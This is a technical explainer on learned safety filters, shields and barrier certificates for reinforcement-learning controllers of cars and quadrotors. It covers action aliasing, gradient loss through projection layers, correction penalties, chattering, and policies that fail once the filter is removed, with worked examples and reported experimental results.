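# How policies exploit learned safety filters, shields and neural barrier certificates

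## What a safety filter does and which parts of it are learned

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls. At each time step, it checks whether the controller's proposed action could lead to a failure, such as a collision. If so, the filter sends the machine a different action. Otherwise, it passes the proposed action through unchanged. Control engineers have built safety filters for cars, quadrotors and walking robots. Much of their appeal is that they work with almost any controller. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) mentions neural networks, hand-designed rules and a human operator's commands as examples.

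An engineer can derive the filter for a simple machine on paper, but for a complicated one, some part of the filter usually has to be trained on data, and trained components make errors. The controller is often trained too, and its training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If the filter fails to stop an unsafe action that earns reward, the controller can learn to take that action routinely.

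The training method is mostly reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. At each step the controller observes a state (for a car, its position and speed), takes an action (how hard to accelerate or brake) and receives a numerical reward and the next state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network. Training aims to find the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that will follow a given action in a given state, and then shift the policy towards actions with high estimates.

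Reinforcement learning algorithms typically assume no knowledge of how the machine behaves, which makes them flexible but leaves them without safety guarantees (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). Penalising crashes in the reward does not solve the problem, because the learner then has to crash often enough for the penalty to have an effect (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*). This is why a safety filter guards the learned controller, which is called the task policy.

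A designer starts from the failure set, the states that the machine must never reach. Blocking only the actions that lead straight into this set would be too late. For example, a driver doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall can no longer stop in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the basic problem of safety-critical control as being that an action that breaks no rule now can make a later catastrophe unavoidable. The filter therefore has to keep the machine inside a smaller region than the set of all non-failure states. This region should be a controlled-invariant set, meaning that some choice of actions can keep the machine in it forever, and it should contain no failure states. From any state outside the largest such set, failure is already unavoidable, at least in the worst case.

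The filter is a function φ that takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the executed action φ(s, a). An intervention is a step at which the two actions differ. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that, everywhere in the largest controlled-invariant safe set, always executes an action that keeps the machine in the set and leaves the proposed action unchanged if it would already do so. Real filters fall short of both requirements.

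### A car and a wall

A car drives straight at a wall d metres away at v metres per second. Its acceleration u can range from −1 m/s² (full braking) to +1 m/s². *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), uses the same limits for its example vehicle. The failure set is d < 0.

Braking fully from speed v takes v seconds and covers v²/2 metres. The car can still avoid the wall exactly when d ≥ v²/2, so a natural function to watch is

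h = d − v²/2,

the distance that will be left over if the car brakes fully from now on. At 2 m/s the car needs 2 m. If it is only 1.5 m from the wall, h is −0.5, and even with the brakes on all the way it arrives at 1 m/s.

As the car moves, d falls at the rate v and v changes at the rate u. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − vu, or

ḣ = −v(1 + u).

Under full braking, ḣ is zero and the spare distance doesn't change. At constant speed it shrinks at rate v, and under full acceleration at 2v.

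What should the filter require of ḣ? The minimal answer goes back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: the car can stay in the set for ever if and only if, at every point on the boundary, some available action keeps h from falling. A filter that acts only on the boundary does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. Demanding ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would be worse, because here it would mean full braking whenever the car moves at all, however far off the wall is. The modern control barrier function (CBF), which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey along with this history, sits between the two. It requires

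ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (More generally, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace αh.) When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it. A car that always obeys the inequality loses its spare distance no faster than the exponential e^(−αt), so h never drops below zero.

Putting the car's ḣ into the inequality gives v(1 + u) ≤ αh. For a moving car, that is a ceiling on acceleration:

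u ≤ αh/v − 1.

The table shows how the ceiling affects a car moving at 2 m/s when α = 1 per second and the task policy proposes full acceleration.

| Distance d (m) | Spare distance h (m) | Ceiling on u (m/s²) | Executed action (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | +3 | +1, unchanged |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | +1, unchanged |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0, hold speed |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5, half braking |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1, full braking |

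The filter does not change the actions of a policy that drives gently. If the policy proposes half braking at 3 m, the car brakes at half strength. At h = 0 the filter allows only full braking. The constant α sets how early the filter starts to limit the policy. With α = 10, the ceiling does not drop below +1 until the car is 2.4 m from the wall, which leaves 40 cm to go from full acceleration to full braking.

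To choose the executed action, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. With p for the proposed action, it finds the u that

minimises (u − p)², subject to −v(1 + u) ≥ −αh and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

Here the answer is the smaller of p and the ceiling. For a machine with many motors, u is a vector, and the same problem picks the allowed action closest to the proposed one. If the dynamics are control-affine, meaning that the action enters them linearly, the barrier condition is also linear in u, and the problem is a quadratic program (a quadratic cost with linear constraints), which a computer can solve in real time. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with bounds on the actuators. For cruise control, Ames and colleagues give the barrier D − τv, the distance to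 the vehicle ahead minus the follower's speed times the minimum time gap.

The car's program has a solution wherever h ≥ 0, because full braking makes ḣ zero, which is at least −αh there. A car standing with its bumper against the wall has ḣ = 0 for every u, so the inequality alone would allow it to accelerate. The theorem rules this out by requiring the controller to vary smoothly enough with the state (Lipschitz continuity). The controller must command full braking at every nearby boundary state in which the car is moving, so it cannot jump to acceleration when the car is stopped at the wall.

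### The conditions on a barrier function

The argument carries over to other machines. A function h of the state proves that a machine can stay safe if it meets three conditions:

1. h is non-negative at every state from which the machine may start.
2. h is negative at every state in the failure set.
3. At every state where h ≥ 0, at least one action within the actuator limits gives ḣ ≥ −αh.

A certificate is a function h that must satisfy certain conditions, and it is sound if those conditions hold at every state where they are required, including states nobody has checked. Many papers use B = −h instead, so safe states have negative values.

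The third condition causes most of the trouble, largely because of the words "within the actuator limits". If the designer of the car's filter had chosen the obvious candidate, h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. A standard repair, the high-order CBF, adds a second requirement that links speed to distance, v ≤ γd for a constant γ, and restricts u to maintain it. With γ = 2, the value Wang and colleagues use in their example, a car 1 m from the wall may travel at 2 m/s, although it needs 2 m to stop. To keep satisfying v ≤ γd, the car would have to brake at 4 m/s², four times what its brakes can deliver, so the program has no solution. In their example, a five-dimensional vehicle on a race track, this method involved no learning, yet the set it certified included many states outside the true safe set for the same reason.

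Mistakes on the cautious side are safer but reduce performance. The function h = d − v² meets all three conditions for the car but makes it keep twice the distance it needs. One machine can have many valid certificates, and most of them certify less than the largest safe set.

### The main designs and their learned parts

*From Learning to Safety* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides safety filtering into two phases. Offline, the designer computes a certificate, normally using a model of the machine's dynamics to check that some action can keep the machine inside the safe set. Online, the filter uses the certificate to correct actions, and it normally needs the model to predict where each proposed action leads. If the model and the certificate both come from data, their errors compound. The designs below differ in which of these parts are learned.

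The simplest learned filter is the one-step projection layer of Dalal and colleagues. It keeps a measurable safety signal, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle, from exceeding a limit C. (The signs reverse for a distance, which has to stay above a minimum.) A neural network takes the state and outputs a vector g, which estimates how sensitive the next value of the signal is to each component of the action. The predicted next value is the current value c plus the product of g and the action. If the prediction for the proposed action p exceeds C, the layer subtracts (g·p + c − C)/(g·g) times g from p, which is just enough to bring the prediction back to the limit. This takes three lines of code, provided that no more than one constraint binds at a time. The layer learns the constraint, in effect a one-step dynamics model of the safety signal alone. The team fitted it once per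 task, on 1,000 episodes of random actions, and reported no violations during the subsequent reinforcement learning in their simulated tasks, in which an object had to stay within boundaries.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that such a layer checks only the next step. If the car is travelling at 2 m/s and the time step is 0.1 s, its distance from the wall one step later is d − 0.2 − 0.005u, so the action changes that distance by half a centimetre at most. A layer that requires only d ≥ 0 at the next step would first intervene about 20 cm from the wall, but the car needs 2 m to stop. Dalal's team were aware of the problem and restrict their claims to physical systems in which actions have relatively short-term consequences. They also place the limit slightly inside the true boundary to leave room for inertia. This is reasonable for slow objects, but a car's stopping distance grows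 with the square of its speed, so a fixed margin that suits one speed is too small at a higher one.

CBF filters deal with this by including the stopping distance in h. Solving the quadratic program above online takes little compute, but finding h is hard because no general formula exists. A neural CBF is a network trained to meet the three barrier conditions, so the certificate itself is learned. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) surveys such methods, including some that train a safe controller alongside the certificate. Wang and colleagues rate neural CBFs as computationally efficient for systems with many state variables, but note that they rely on a nominal controller. The quadratic program still needs a dynamics model to compute ḣ, and that model may be learned too.

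Two variants avoid the online model. The filter ultimately uses only a linear inequality on the action, a(x)·u ≥ b(x), so Lavanakul and colleagues train a network to output a and b directly. In a correct filter for the car, a is −v and b is v − αh. In the supervised version of their method, they sample states from a set already known to be controlled-invariant, hold random actions for a short time and label each action by whether the machine left the set. The training loss usually penalizes classing an unsafe action as safe more heavily than the opposite mistake. The second variant, by He and colleagues, learns a barrier that takes both the state and the action as input, so the filter can score a proposal without predicting the next state. It drops the linear form because that form can make the filter too conservative when the true constraint on actions is curved.

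Reachability filters compute the largest safe set, not just a valid one. The designer picks a margin function, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and defines the value of a state as the smallest margin that will occur from there on if the machine takes the best avoiding actions. For the car, the margin is d and the best avoiding action is full braking, so the value is d − v²/2. This is the same function as h, though the two generally differ. The value function also yields a fallback policy, which takes the action that keeps the value highest at each state. The filter executes the proposed action if the next state has a non-negative value, and otherwise switches to the fallback. In principle this interferes as little as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that the machine can chatter, flipping between the two controllers, if the task policy keeps driving it to the boundary.

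Computing the value exactly means storing it on a grid over all state variables. For their five-variable vehicle, Wang's team used 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million, and they put the practical limit on standard hardware at around six variables. Beyond that, designers train a network. One way is to use reinforcement learning with an altered critic. An ordinary critic adds up rewards, whereas a safety critic Q tracks the worst margin:

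Q(x, u) = min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) },

where l(x) is the margin at the current state and x′ is the next state. In these filters the safety critic and the fallback policy are both learned, and errors in one feed into the other, because the critic's targets depend on what the best next action would be.

A predictive filter searches for a safe plan at every step instead of relying on a stored certificate. In the version that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe, the filter looks for a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon that stays close to what the policy proposes, respects all constraints even under bounded disturbances, and ends in a terminal set where a known controller can hold the machine safely. It executes the first action and repeats the search at the next step. A state counts as safe if such a plan exists. This design needs more online computation and less offline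 work than the others. A variant that needs less computation simulates one fixed manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, instead of optimising over many, and accepts the proposed action if the manoeuvre would still succeed afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs from this family by the sets of states in which each stays inactive. In a predictive filter, the dynamics model and the backup manoeuvre can be learned.

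Shields come from formal verification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a specification in temporal logic, which can express rules about sequences of events (the paper's example is that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds). The method combines this specification with a coarse finite model of the environment and solves the result as a game in which the environment moves first and the system responds. The states from which the system can always win play the role of the controlled-invariant set. A shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or come after it and correct unsafe choices. Nothing in the original shield is learned. Its guarantee holds only if the finite model allows for everything the real environment might do. If that model is estimated from data, the guarantee depends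 on how accurate the estimate is.

All five designs take the state as given. On a real car, d comes from a radar or a camera, often through another neural network. In that case, perception is also a learned part of the filter, even if the designer derived h by hand.

### What "exploit" means

When a policy trains with a filter in place, the executed action determines both the reward and how the machine moves. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, in a modified learning problem where the reward for proposing action a in state s is r(s, φ(s, a)) and φ(s, a) is the action the filter outputs. For the learning algorithm, the filter is like friction or gravity, one of the regularities that determine which actions lead to which rewards.

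A policy exploits a filter when reward optimisation settles on behaviour that earns reward because the filter is there or because the filter is wrong. The first case can occur even with a correct h. If the car is rewarded for getting close to the wall quickly, a policy that proposes full acceleration at every step will do well, since the filter does all the braking. The policy never has to learn to brake, which does no harm until someone removes the filter. The second case requires an error, such as a region where the learned h is positive although the car can no longer stop. If driving through that region earns more reward than avoiding it, training will push the policy into it.

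Neither case implies intent, because an algorithm that keeps adjusting weights towards higher return can produce either one without the policy representing the filter or planning to defeat it. Errors in a filter do not by themselves show exploitation, since a policy with random weights will run into some of them by chance. Evidence of exploitation would be that a policy trained for reward reaches the filter's errors, or triggers its interventions, more often than a policy without that training.

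## Why a filtered policy keeps proposing unsafe actions

When the car from the earlier example is 4 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the filter caps its acceleration at 0. The car therefore holds its speed whether the policy proposes +0.1 m/s² or +1 m/s². Both proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward, so experience in this state gives the policy no reason to prefer the gentler one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing.

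Many filters for continuous actions use projection, which replaces a proposal with the closest allowed action. Suppose an action has two components and the filter requires a₁ ≤ 1. The proposals (1.2, 0.4) and (3, 0.4) both become (1, 0.4), while (3, 0.9) becomes (1, 0.9). The projection removes the part of the proposal that points straight out of the allowed set, along the normal to its edge, and keeps the part along the edge. If the filter also requires a₂ ≤ 1, every proposal with both components above 1 becomes (1, 1), so the filter removes the differences in both components. For any convex set of allowed actions (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), all proposals along an outward normal from an edge point become that point.

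A filter that switches to a fallback policy gives the learner even less information about the proposals it rejects, because in a given state they all lead to the same fallback action. A shield that gives the learner a list of allowed actions avoids the problem, since the learner can't propose anything else.

Aliasing does not reduce the return if the best allowed action lies on the edge of the allowed set and the filter maps the policy's proposal to that action. It does reduce the return when the best allowed action is inside the set and the policy's proposals are outside. Whether training can bring the proposals back inside depends on how the learning algorithm treats the filter.

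### Filter in the environment, or filter in the policy

The difference is clearest for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in the same state. Write π(s) for the proposal, θ for the policy's weights and Q(s, a) for the critic's estimate of the return. The algorithm asks how the proposal changes with the weights and how Q changes with the action, and multiplies the two:

∇J = E[ ∇θπ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a) ].

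Here J is the expected return and E is an average over the states the policy visits.

In the first arrangement the filter is part of the environment, and the critic scores proposals. The gradient is

∇J = E[ ∇θπ(s) · ∇ₐQ_env(s, a) ], evaluated at a = π(s).

Aliased proposals, which the filter maps to the same action, have the same return. Outside the allowed set, an accurate Q_env is therefore flat along the normal to the set's boundary, so the policy update does not move the proposal closer to the set.

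In the second arrangement the projection is the last layer of the policy network. The critic scores only executed actions, which are always allowed, so it never has to cover the flat region. But the chain rule now includes the derivative of the projection:

∇J = E[ ∇θπ(s) · M(s) · ∇ₐQ_pol(s, a) ], evaluated at a = φ(s, π(s)).

M is the Jacobian of the projection. It records how much each component of the executed action changes when a component of the proposal changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) derives it as M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ, where the columns of N are unit vectors along the binding edges and H accounts for their curvature. If the limits are linear, M is NNᵀ. M is the identity when the proposal is inside the set and loses rank whenever a limit binds. With only a₁ ≤ 1 binding, M keeps changes in a₂ and sets changes in a₁ to zero.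 At the corner (1, 1), M is zero.

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. Their toy example is a network whose single output must not be negative. Projecting that output onto the non-negative numbers is the same as applying a ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. So while the raw output is negative, small changes to the weights don't change the action.

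The optimal value is nonetheless the same whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both arrangements, the state leads to a proposed action, the filter converts it into an executed action, and the executed action leads to a reward and a next state. Markgraf and colleagues use this to prove that any policy in one arrangement has a counterpart in the other that produces the same rewards and next states, so the optimal values are equal. The choice of arrangement affects only how training reaches the optimum.

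For some algorithms even that difference disappears. A stochastic policy draws its proposal from a probability distribution, and its gradient is

∇J = E[ Â · ∇θ log π(a | s) ],

where Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the critic expected. A filter inside such a policy seems to cause trouble, because the projection piles whole strips of proposals onto single edge points and the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues showed that the algorithm can use the probability of the original proposal, as long as the advantage is that of the executed action. If the critic estimates only the value of a state, the advantage comes from observed rewards and state values, which are the same in both arrangements. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same initial weights, the two then make identical updates at every iteration.

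### One action and one limit

In a one-step task, suppose the filter allows only actions a ≤ 1 and the true value of an executed action is −(a − 0.5)². The best action is 0.5, with value 0. If the policy proposes 3, the filter changes it to 1, which earns −0.25.

With the filter in the environment, every proposal above 1 has a value of −0.25, so the slope at 3 is zero and so is the update. With the filter in the policy, the critic's slope at the executed action is −2(1 − 0.5) = −1, which correctly implies that a lower action would be better. But M is zero because the limit binds, so their product is zero. In both arrangements, the policy keeps proposing 3 and losing 0.25.

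Gros and colleagues warn that leaving M out generally biases the gradient. In this example the bias helps, because the slope of −1 reaches the weights and lowers the proposal to 1 and then to 0.5. But if the true value were −(a − 2)², the slope at the edge would be +2, and the proposal would climb without limit while the executed action stayed at 1.

Random exploration can also move the policy away from unsafe proposals if some proposals land inside the safe set. If the proposals are normally distributed around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, about 2% fall below 1. Most of these earn more than −0.25, so they pull the mean down, but only weakly. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically none fall below 1 and the policy stays where it is.

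Large noise can even make unsafe proposals worthwhile. At a standard deviation of 1, a policy with its mean at 0.5 loses 0.59 on average, because many of its proposals land far below the best action. A mean of about 2.1 loses only 0.24, because the filter cuts most proposals back to 1. While the noise stays that large, the reward favours a mean outside the allowed set, even though the filter is correct.

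Training without the filter and adding it afterwards can reduce value in another way. Gros and colleagues point out that the allowed action closest to the best unrestricted one need not be the best allowed action. Suppose the value is −(a₁ − 2)² − (a₁ − a₂)² and the filter requires a₁ ≤ 1. The best unrestricted action is (2, 2), which the filter changes to (1, 2), worth −2, but (1, 1) is also allowed and worth −1. For Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, they propose searching only the allowed set from the start.

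### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy for aliasing is to penalize the policy for each correction. When training with filters, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtracted α times a penalty from the original reward. They got their best results when the penalty was the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions.

A fixed penalty per intervention would not solve the one-dimensional case, because it would lower the value of every proposal above 1 by the same amount and leave the slope at zero. The squared penalty w(a − 1)² changes the value above the limit to −0.25 − w(a − 1)², which has slope −2w(a − 1). With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the proposal moves from 3 to 2.6, then 2.28, then about 2.02. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the limit.

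With exact gradients, a proposal that starts above 1 approaches 1 but never crosses it, because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero at the limit. The policy no longer proposes wildly unsafe actions, but it still executes 1 and loses 0.25. A proposal of 0.99 would move to 0.5, because the slope of the true value just inside the limit is −1.

Training is less exact in practice, which can help. The value has a kink at the limit, with slope 0 on one side and −1 on the other. A neural network will usually smooth the kink, and the resulting in-between slope is enough to move the proposal across the limit. Exploration has a similar effect: with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, half the proposals fall inside the set, and nearly all of those earn more than −0.25. Even without a penalty, an imperfect critic may have some slope where the exact one would be flat, though that slope can point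 the wrong way. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect the flat critic to be less of an obstacle in practice than the zero-gradient problem, where M removes the signal however accurate the critic is.

When the filter is a layer of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not bypass M, so the penalty has to act on the proposal directly. One method adds the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action to the policy's training loss for each sampled state. This loss counts only the current correction, so it can push a proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further.

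Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic instead. It estimates Q_pen, the discounted sum of current and future penalties, and it scores the original proposal. The gradient becomes

∇J = E[ ∇θπ(s) · M(s) · ∇ₐQ_pol ] − E[ ∇θπ(s) · ∇ₐQ_pen ],

and the second term contains no M. Since Q_pen includes future corrections, it can favour an action inside the set over one on the edge if the edge action would lead to states where the filter has to intervene again. In the one-step example there is no future, so an exact penalty critic would stop at the limit as well.

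Lin and colleagues train the policy without differentiating the projection. Their method projects the proposed action onto the allowed set and computes the critic's slope there. It then finds the allowed action farthest in the direction that increases the critic's value and moves a small part of the way towards it. Ordinary regression pulls the policy's output towards the resulting reference action. If the allowed range in the example is −1 to 1, the method projects 3 to 1, finds a slope of −1 and picks −1 as the farthest action. Moving 5% of the way there gives a reference of 0.9. This target is inside the allowed set, and the method needs no penalty weight, but it requires the set to be convex and bounded.

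### What happened in training

The best-known projection layer is OptLayer, which Pham and colleagues introduced in 2018. Lin and colleagues added it to DDPG, a standard algorithm for deterministic policies, and measured the gradients on a simulated task in which the policy distributes 150 bikes among five stations. The gradient with respect to the final action was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the policy's proposal before the layer was close to zero most of the time, and the policy learned almost nothing.

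OptLayer did better on a simulated reaching task with a limit on joint torques, where its average return was −7.3, against −11.2 for DDPG with a projection outside the policy (higher is better). On a simulated running robot with a power limit, OptLayer did worse, with 1,399 against 2,747 for the outside projection. The method based on reference actions did better than both, with −4.8 on the reaching task and 6,513 on the running robot, where only 3% of its proposals broke the limit. According to Lin and colleagues, outside projection has trouble partly because the critic learns from executed actions, but the algorithm mostly uses the critic's slope at proposals outside the allowed set, where the critic has no data.

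Markgraf and colleagues ran the more systematic comparison. They compared TD3, a successor of DDPG that learns a deterministic policy, and A2C, which learns a stochastic policy and a state-value critic. The four tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a simulated quadrotor, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. For each configuration they trained seven policies and tested each policy on ten random seeds. They tried four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. The table gives mean returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights wherever a penalty applies.

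| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter in the policy did clearly worse than the filter in the environment on every task but the pendulum. On those three tasks, several training runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge, but no runs failed with the filter in the environment. This fits the argument that M always removes part of the signal, whereas the flat critic matters only to the extent that the critic is accurate.

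Both remedies fixed the convergence problems. The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and the building, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly go together and the best action is often inside the set. The per-sample loss did better in navigation, where an obstacle always lies between start and goal. The best allowed action there tends to be on the edge of the set, so a method that stops at the edge loses little. These differences are less certain than they look in the table because the returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 20 in navigation. Choosing the best of four weights after the fact also makes all three remedies look better than they are.

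On the quadrotor, the finished TD3 policies kept proposing unsafe actions. They triggered an average of 194 interventions per episode with the filter in the environment, and almost 200 with the filter in the policy. With the filter in the environment, a reward penalty with weight 2 cut interventions to 46 per episode and improved the return.

Penalties did not always work this way. On the pendulum, TD3 with the filter in the environment rarely triggered the filter even without a penalty, and a penalty weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the navigation task, penalties made A2C worse at every weight. At weights of 1 and 2, the average number of interventions per episode rose from 57 to 100. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the conflict in that task between reaching the goal and staying safe, and to how well A2C already performed without a penalty.

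As the theory predicts, the unmodified versions of A2C gave identical results regardless of where the filter was placed. On the pendulum, both performed very poorly, with a return of −177 and 170 interventions per episode. A penalty weight of 0.5 raised the return to −25 and reduced interventions to fewer than one per episode. A stochastic policy therefore avoids the rank loss but can still get stuck outside the allowed set.

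Differentiating through the filter slows training. The slowdown was smallest in navigation, where the filter only has to check that one action lies in a given set. Training there took about 3.6 times as long with the filter in the policy as with it in the environment. In the quadrotor and building tasks, the filter has to check that every state the system might reach next lies in a safe set, and training took up to 12 times as long. For TD3, the best version with the filter in the policy always matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, so the choice depends on whether the gain justifies the extra computing time.

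### Chattering

A policy that keeps pushing against a limit can also cause chattering with filters other than the reachability filters already mentioned. Near the limit, the filter replaces the proposed action with one that may push the opposite way. The machine moves away slightly, so the next proposal is safe and the filter lets it through. The machine then returns to the limit and the cycle repeats.

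*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) traces much of this to the filter's objective. A standard predictive filter plans many steps ahead to check safety, but it minimises only the correction at the next step. It can therefore let the machine come very close to the limit and then make a large correction. This can undermine the safety guarantee as well as the performance. The guarantee assumes a bound on the model's errors, which engineers usually measure during smoother motion, and rapid switching may produce errors that exceed it.

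Their remedy is to minimise the corrections over the next M steps together:

minimise Σ w(j) · ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1.

Here uⱼ is the planned action j steps ahead, π(xⱼ) is the action that the policy would propose then, and the weights w(j) shrink with j (the paper uses 0.85ʲ). With M = 1 this is the standard filter. The safety constraints stay the same, so the guarantee still holds. The filter predicts the future proposals by running the policy for M steps on its model of the machine. This works for a neural network, which the filter can query whenever it needs to, but not for a human operator.

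When the policy is heading for a limit, the one-step filter does nothing until the next action would be unsafe. The multi-step filter includes the large correction expected a few steps later in its calculation, and makes small corrections now if they reduce the total correction.

In a test on a small Crazyflie quadrotor, the controller tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 m to either side, but the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 m. The controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, which involves no learning, so chattering can occur without a learned policy. Over five flights per filter, planning ten corrections ahead cut the average oscillation near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. A measure of how abruptly the commands changed fell by 80%, and the largest correction fell by about a third.

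The smoother filter corrected the drone more often, at 194 of 497 time steps on average, against 76 for the one-step filter. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much a filter disturbs the machine, because many small corrections can disturb it less than a few large ones. Penalising every rapid change in the commands instead led to 299 corrections, and in simulation it also altered fast trajectories that were safe. In simulation, the smoother filter's optimisation problem took about 7% longer to solve for M = 2 and 60% longer for M = 10.

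The simulations used a cart balancing a pole and included two policies trained by reinforcement learning. The multi-step filter reduced the abruptness of the commands by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. The team chose starting states from which the unfiltered controllers broke the limits at least five times, so these figures are for hard cases.

A multi-step filter responds more gently to a policy that pushes against the limit, but the policy keeps pushing. Aliasing helps explain why a learned policy does this. When the filter corrects an action, a slightly milder proposal usually leads to the same executed action, so chattering gives the policy no direct reason to propose milder actions. Any loss of reward from chattering can affect the policy's learning only through the steps in between, when its proposals pass unchanged. A penalty on corrections gives the policy a direct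 reason at the corrected steps themselves. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later combined such a penalty with filtering during training, and on a real quadrotor the resulting policy flew more smoothly than one that was filtered only after training.

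## Policies that depend on the filter, and what happens when it is removed

The car whose policy proposes full acceleration at every step is safe only while the filter brakes for it. If someone switches the filter off when the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the car hits the wall 2.9 seconds later at 4.9 m/s.

Training behind a filter does not teach a policy to avoid unsafe actions. Because of action aliasing, a mild proposal and a reckless one earn the same reward once the filter has corrected both. The car also never crashes during training, because the filter keeps it out of every state where h is negative, so neither the policy nor the critic learns anything about those states. Without the filter, one unsafe proposal can take the car into a state the policy was never trained on, and the policy's next proposal may well make things worse.

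A policy trained with a safety filter doesn't always come to depend on it. If the reward already favours staying away from the limits, the policy can learn to propose safe actions even without a penalty for unsafe ones. Running the trained policy with and without the filter shows whether it depends on the filter.

### A quadrotor with the filter on and off

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this with a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor and a predictive filter. They trained stochastic policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, and at each of the 250 time steps it earned up to 1 point, depending on its distance from the reference path. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the drone could not follow the whole figure-eight without breaking them.

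The team trained four versions of the policy with the filter correcting their actions. Every episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan, and each correction incurred a penalty of α times its squared size. Four other versions trained without the filter and received a fixed penalty β for each step in which they broke a limit. The team trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states.

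| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
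| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The policies trained at α = 0.1 and α = 1 have the highest returns of all eight with the filter on, but they can't do the task without it. A return of 11.2 averages 0.045 per step, which is what a drone would get by staying 1.25 m off the path for the whole flight.

At α = 10 and α = 100, the average return holds up when the filter is removed. But at α = 10, the standard deviation of the return is 50 points without the filter and 14 with it, so some of the unfiltered flights probably went badly.

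The return measures only the drone's distance from the path, so a high return without the filter doesn't mean the drone flew safely. The policies that trained without a filter scored up to 22 points more when they flew without one, presumably because they could follow the path beyond the limits. The team counted violations separately, and all eight versions broke the constraints once the filter was off. Larger penalties made violations rarer but did not eliminate them.

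In theory, even a very small α should teach the policy to propose safe actions. Whenever the filter corrects a proposal, the policy could have proposed the corrected action itself and moved the drone in exactly the same way without the penalty, so the best policy never triggers the filter. The results at α = 0.1 and α = 1 show how far from that optimum real training can stop. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that in practice nothing guarantees that the trained policy always proposes safe actions.

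The filter protected the drone during training. The few remaining violations occurred because the team allowed the filter to break the state limits, with a penalty, so that its optimisation problem always had a solution.

The team also trained policies in a more detailed simulation and flew them on a real Crazyflie. The filter was on in every flight, so the flights don't show what happens when it is removed. The best policy trained with the filter (α = 1) scored 316.1 out of a possible 375 points. Policies trained without it scored 311.7 with a penalty for breaking the limits (β = 1) and 263.5 with no penalty. Training with the filter was only slightly better than training with the penalty in flight, but it had a clearer advantage during training, when 6.3% of steps broke a limit, compared with 14.3% with the penalty and 47.7% with neither.

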